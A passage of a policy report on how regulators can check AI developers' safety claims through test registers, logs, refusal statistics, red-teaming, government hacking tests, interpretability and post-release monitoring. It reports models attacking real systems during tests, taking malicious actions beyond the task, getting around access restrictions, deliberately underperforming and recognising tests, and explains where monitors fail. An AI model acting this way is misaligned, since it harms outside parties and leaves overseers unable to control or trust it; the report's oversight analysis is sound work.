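Anthropic's first search also missed some relevant runs because the AI agents it used to find the transcripts overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and then found the fourth incident, from January. Preparing for METR's investigation therefore corrected the company's count before the investigation began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

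A test register would have made such a mistake less likely. Before each test, staff would record the model, the set-up, the planned number of runs and whether the model should have internet access. Anthropic could then have started its review with a complete list of tests instead of having to search for them. An auditor could also compare the register with the network logs to find tests that had internet access when the register said they shouldn't. The register alone wouldn't have revealed the fault, since staff would have entered what they believed. It also wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking the rules of a test.

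According to Tarnfield, a register would also make it harder to leave out unfavourable runs, as long as an auditor compared the register with records of computing use.

Interviews might have helped most at OpenAI, where different people knew different parts of what happened. In June an inspector could have talked to the team that had seen agents reach the internet and to the staff who handled the alert on the 27th. Together, their accounts might have persuaded the company to keep the tests closed in July. But the on-call staff had decided there was no need to stop, and an inspector who heard their reasons might have agreed. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI has since created a new process for reporting safety issues internally. That should help warnings reach the right people even without an inspector.

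Logs also have to be interpreted, which sometimes takes further experiments. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement, after staff re-ran the models from various points in the transcripts with the evidence changed to make it clearer that the systems were real. The changes made little difference to what Mythos 5 did until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

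An inspector with only the transcripts might have accepted the first explanation. Repeating the experiment requires both the logs and the same version of the model, so a company should keep both. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google has said that it doesn't consider its own incidents a case of misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers didn't want). Gemini stopped after identifying the systems as belonging to real companies, which supports Google's view. But Anthropic's first assessment also sounded reasonable, and an outsider would need similar access to test Google's.

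AI tools that read logs can make the same mistake as people. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the three main incidents, those that review a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's statements that everything was simulated had misled them too. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught these behaviours reliably.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company made the estimate after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for. An auditor could get better evidence by planting a few rule-breaking transcripts that the company hadn't seen and counting how many its monitors flagged.

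### The developers' case on security and cost

Developers have a good reason not to publish all their test logs. Transcripts of a successful cyberattack can contain working attack methods, passwords and the names of victims. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved, though it released a lightly redacted one from the Mythos 5 incident. Such transcripts could also help criminals if they leaked from a regulator.

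This is a strong argument against publication but a weaker one against inspection. Anthropic has agreed to give METR broad access to the transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with it. The investigation will initially last eight weeks. A regulator could arrange similar access on the company's own computers if its inspectors had the skills to use it.

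A more serious objection to stricter controls on testing is that they could take engineering effort and delay research. OpenAI paused some training after the attack and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. It says the security and alignment work took substantial engineering effort and significantly delayed its research. A rule that made companies wait for an inspector before every test could also delay the discovery of real dangers, since companies run these tests to find out which safeguards a model needs.

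Keeping and searching logs is cheaper than that. In its wide search, Anthropic used a simple scan to narrow 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. If each review cost $1, a price chosen only for illustration, Claude's reviews would have cost about $9 million. That is a noticeable expense, but a large developer could afford it, and routine checks of the most dangerous tests would involve far fewer transcripts.

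These investigations were possible only because the companies still had their test logs, which SB 53 doesn't require them to keep. After the Hugging Face attack, several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. Such a request can't recover logs that a company has already deleted, and Anthropic didn't find the transcripts of its fourth incident until about seven months after the incident happened.

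## Can testing show how a model will behave?

Tarnfield's fourth claim is that Tarnfield-2 refuses 99% of harmful requests. An official can test this without the company's records, but the model's responses to testers don't establish how it will respond to users later.

### The margin of error

Suppose an official draws 1,000 requests at random from a large agreed pool, and Tarnfield-2 refuses 990 of them. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives

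1.96 × √(0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points, so the refusal rate for the whole pool is probably between 98.4% and 99.6%. The formula is slightly inaccurate for rates this close to 100%, and an exact calculation gives 98.2% to 99.5%. The true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from half the 1% that Tarnfield admits to nearly twice that. To shrink the margin to 0.1 points, the official would need about 38,000 requests.

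If the model refuses every request, the formula gives a useless margin of zero, so statisticians use a different rule. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives np ≈ 3, so the official can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Requests refused without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits | Failures a day among 100 million harmful requests | Failures a day among 100,000 |
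|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.1 |

A model that makes no errors on 1,000 harmful test requests could still fail on 0.3% of harmful requests in use. If it received 100 million requests a day and all were harmful, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. Most requests to a public chatbot are harmless, and if only one in 1,000 were harmful, there would be 300 failures a day.

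At a cent per answer, a larger test with three million answers would cost only $30,000 to run. But somebody would have to write three million different harmful requests, and software would have to score the answers. A scoring program that misjudges one answer in 1,000 would make about 3,000 mistakes, which could easily outnumber the real failures.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 1,000 requests are really 50 ideas in 20 wordings each, and the correlation between the model's responses to two wordings of the same idea is 0.5. The sample then carries about as much information as

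1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

independent requests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

The margin of error also applies only to the pool of requests that the official sampled. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate can't be compared directly with Tarnfield's 99%, because OpenAI's prompts may be much harder. China's standard has the same weakness, since it requires a model to refuse 95% of a set of questions that the company itself writes. A model's refusal rate can also depend on who is using it, since OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts that it considers higher-risk.

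### Users who search for failures

Testing a model on a random sample of ordinary questions can predict how often it will fail on other questions from the same pool, but not how it will respond to someone who reads a refusal and rewords the request.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who tries 15 times has a 14% chance of getting at least one, and a user who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. Skilled users do better because they learn from each refusal. Once one of them finds a wording that works, others can copy it, and the model's failure rate among people who know it may be close to 100%. The official's random sample would still show 99% refusals, because it probably wouldn't include that wording.

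OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two measures of how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file that it reads. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks chosen from its public contests to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but an official who saw only the first result would probably underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

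Tarnfield's claim would be more useful if Tarnfield also stated how many attempts the attackers had, how skilled they were, and how often they succeeded at least once. OpenAI does something like this with automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, it counts the model as passing only if none produces unsafe help. This is still a limited search, and a better attacker might find a failure these attackers missed.

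### What a failed search shows

If Tarnfield-2 writes working attack code for a tester even once, it doesn't always refuse, but 1,000 refusals don't prove that it always will. Similarly, a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may have needed more time, better tools or a different prompt.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-5.6 Sol model would attack a service they had no permission to attack. It took the hardest problems in the ExploitGym hacking test and put a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that was off limits. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI warned that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

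The warning was justified. Britain's AI Security Institute put Astra in a different simulation, where earlier attempts at a difficult hacking task had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to the same system card, Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, including creating fake identities and trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. All the systems were simulated, so nobody was harmed.

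Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack, told readers not to take comfort from results that fall from a high rate to almost zero. The news site Transformer quoted him as saying that such results suggest OpenAI fixed specific problems rather than their cause. OpenAI replied that it did not build training exercises to target this test, and that it wrote some of its other tests after it finished training Astra. In one of those later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%. The drop is decent evidence of a broader improvement, but Astra's 19% rate shows that the underlying behaviour hasn't gone away.

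### The British government's test of a hacking model

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report on hacking, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, is a good example of what a government can establish by testing a model itself. It describes the institute's hardest simulated company network so far, which, unlike its earlier network, had no deliberately planted way in. The institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

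| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can be 95% confident that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under these conditions. At the median cost per run, all 12 would have cost about $2,000. The main expense was the network, which took five months to design, build and secure. Both Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it.

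The test conditions limit what the result proves. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error initially gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold in the network. The test therefore shows that the models can take over such a network from the inside, but it is weaker evidence that they can break in from the outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

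No security team was watching the network, so the test didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results show what the models can do rather than what OpenAI lets the public do with them.

These limits don't mean the models are less capable than the test showed, and the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". It also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

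An earlier result shows how easily a few attempts can mislead. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on the AI Security Institute's easier network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have seen all three fail about a third of the time. The model's partial progress would still have been a useful warning, since it completed an average of 22 steps.

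### Tests that the model recognises

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of everyday coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model recognises a test, it may behave better, so good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. For this reason, Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

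A model's ability to recognise tests could have a large effect on its measured refusal rate. Suppose an official tests Tarnfield-2 on 1,000 requests that it should refuse. It recognises 900 as tests and refuses them all, but fails to refuse 10 of the other 100. Its measured failure rate is 1%, but its failure rate in ordinary use could be 10%. Testing more requests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

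Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK institute doesn't know to what extent Astra attacked outside targets in the simulation because it had worked out that they weren't real. If Astra attacks only when it is right that the targets aren't real, the 60 bad runs are much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models attacked real systems that they wrongly believed were simulated, so officials can't ignore the result.

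Testers can reduce the problem by using real work instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI ran a simulation in which it took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next turn. Its monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI gave another model pairs of responses, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated response 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

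OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test recognition explains the whole improvement, but the check works only if models that recognise a test mention it in their reasoning.

### What access to the weights adds

An inspector who has the model's weights (white-box access) can investigate a low score or a high refusal rate by fine-tuning the model, steering it, or reading its internal activity, as well as by examining what it writes.

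Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that the model has but doesn't normally show. For Tarnfield's cyberattack test, the inspector would:

1. train a copy of Tarnfield-2 on a small set of solved hacking tasks, to encourage it to try its best;
2. test the copy on different tasks, so that it can't repeat the solutions it has just seen;
3. give the same training to a comparable model that is known to be poor at hacking.

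If Tarnfield-2's score rose from 26% to 60% while the other model's barely moved, the training probably brought out an existing ability, because a few examples can't teach a model that much. If neither improved, the inspector couldn't rule out the ability, since different examples might have brought it out. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. Testing a model without them is a fair test of the danger if somebody steals the weights, but not of how the public product behaves.

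Steering means strengthening or weakening a pattern in a model's internal activity while it runs. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Signs of harm were combining with an internal pattern linked to refusal, which drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Weakening that one pattern raised accuracy to 93%.

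An official who saw only the 48.1% might have concluded that the model couldn't answer the questions. Steering showed that it could, because weakening a refusal pattern can't supply the answers to more than 50 questions. The researchers call this finding preliminary, though, and they already knew the model could answer the questions. In this case, an official with API access could have learned the same thing by removing the sentence about harm. Steering is more useful when the tester doesn't know what makes a model underperform, but the right pattern is then harder to find.

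The third method is to read the model's internal activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that uses a mathematical map at each layer of a network to identify the concepts the model is working with at that layer. Another Anthropic tool translates internal activity into sentences. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's researchers used it to look for signs that the model recognised tests. They found such signs more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with a background rate of 4% in ordinary use. On seven evaluations, the model's written reasoning had contained no sign of this. A rate just above 5% would be hard to distinguish from noise, but an inspector who found a much higher rate would have reason to give that test less weight.

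Internal evidence is easy to misuse. In an experiment by Yoo, a language model wrote reports on AI policy. Reports using only internal evidence cited far more of it than ordinary reports did, but tied their claims less closely to the policy text. Reviewers scored that connection 3.25 out of 5, against 4.52 for reports that used ordinary evidence. When the model had both kinds, the score was 4.50 and reviewers found the reports slightly more useful. The reports were about policy texts, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how well inspectors would use Tarnfield-2's weights.

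Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026, the team reported that a complete account had proved difficult and that it now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate internal activity into text are more promising. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them, but the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

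Regulators should not accept a clean scan of Tarnfield-2's internal activity as proof that the model is safe. A suspicious scan is more useful because it gives inspectors something specific to test.

### Monitoring after release

Even if Tarnfield reports every test and never substitutes another model, its test results can become outdated after release, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out. The remaining evidence is how the model behaves in use.

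Monitoring can find failures that are far too rare for a test. At 100 million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 100 times a day. A test of 1,000 requests would have a 0.1% chance of including one. Monitoring also covers users who search for failures, including those whose methods no tester has thought of.

OpenAI introduced a system of this kind with GPT-6 Astra. When the model uses tools, a monitor checks the user's input, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results for signs that the model is going beyond its instructions. OpenAI based the system on its in-house version, which can alert staff with the power to stop the work.

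Rare failures are hard to pick out, however. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and 1,000 of them lead to failures. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. Staff would have to check more than 100 flags to find each real failure, or rely on a second program to sort the flags.

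Missed failures are even harder to count. If an auditor read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and found no failures, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate among all unflagged conversations below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 100,000 missed failures a day. Fewer flags could mean that Tarnfield-2 had become safer or that its monitor had become worse, so officials would also need to test the monitor with known failures.

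A monitor can also act too late. OpenAI warns, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that its monitor may miss misaligned behaviour and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. A developer could hold risky actions until the monitor has checked them, but this would slow the product. If a model gives a user dangerous instructions, flagging the answer an hour later does little good unless staff can find the user.

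Monitors that depend on a model's written reasoning may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to reveal misbehaviour and that, when told to, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected. The company expects that further declines would soon leave it much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour. Lindsey gives the same concern as a reason to develop monitors that read a model's internal activity instead.

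At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised that the company would stop scaling up its models if its ability to monitor them fell below a certain level. The publication Transformer objects that nobody outside the company knows that level. Without a published measure and threshold, a regulator couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

Regulators also depend on the developer for most of this evidence. Tarnfield would hold the conversations, run the monitor and decide what counted as a failure, and its monthly totals would be another filing. Officials could check the totals by reading a sample of conversations, but these contain users' private questions, business documents and medical details. Tarnfield could remove names before showing the conversations to an inspector, though removing too much might hide the context needed to judge an answer. If Tarnfield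 released the weights publicly, even the company would have no record of how people used the copies they ran themselves.
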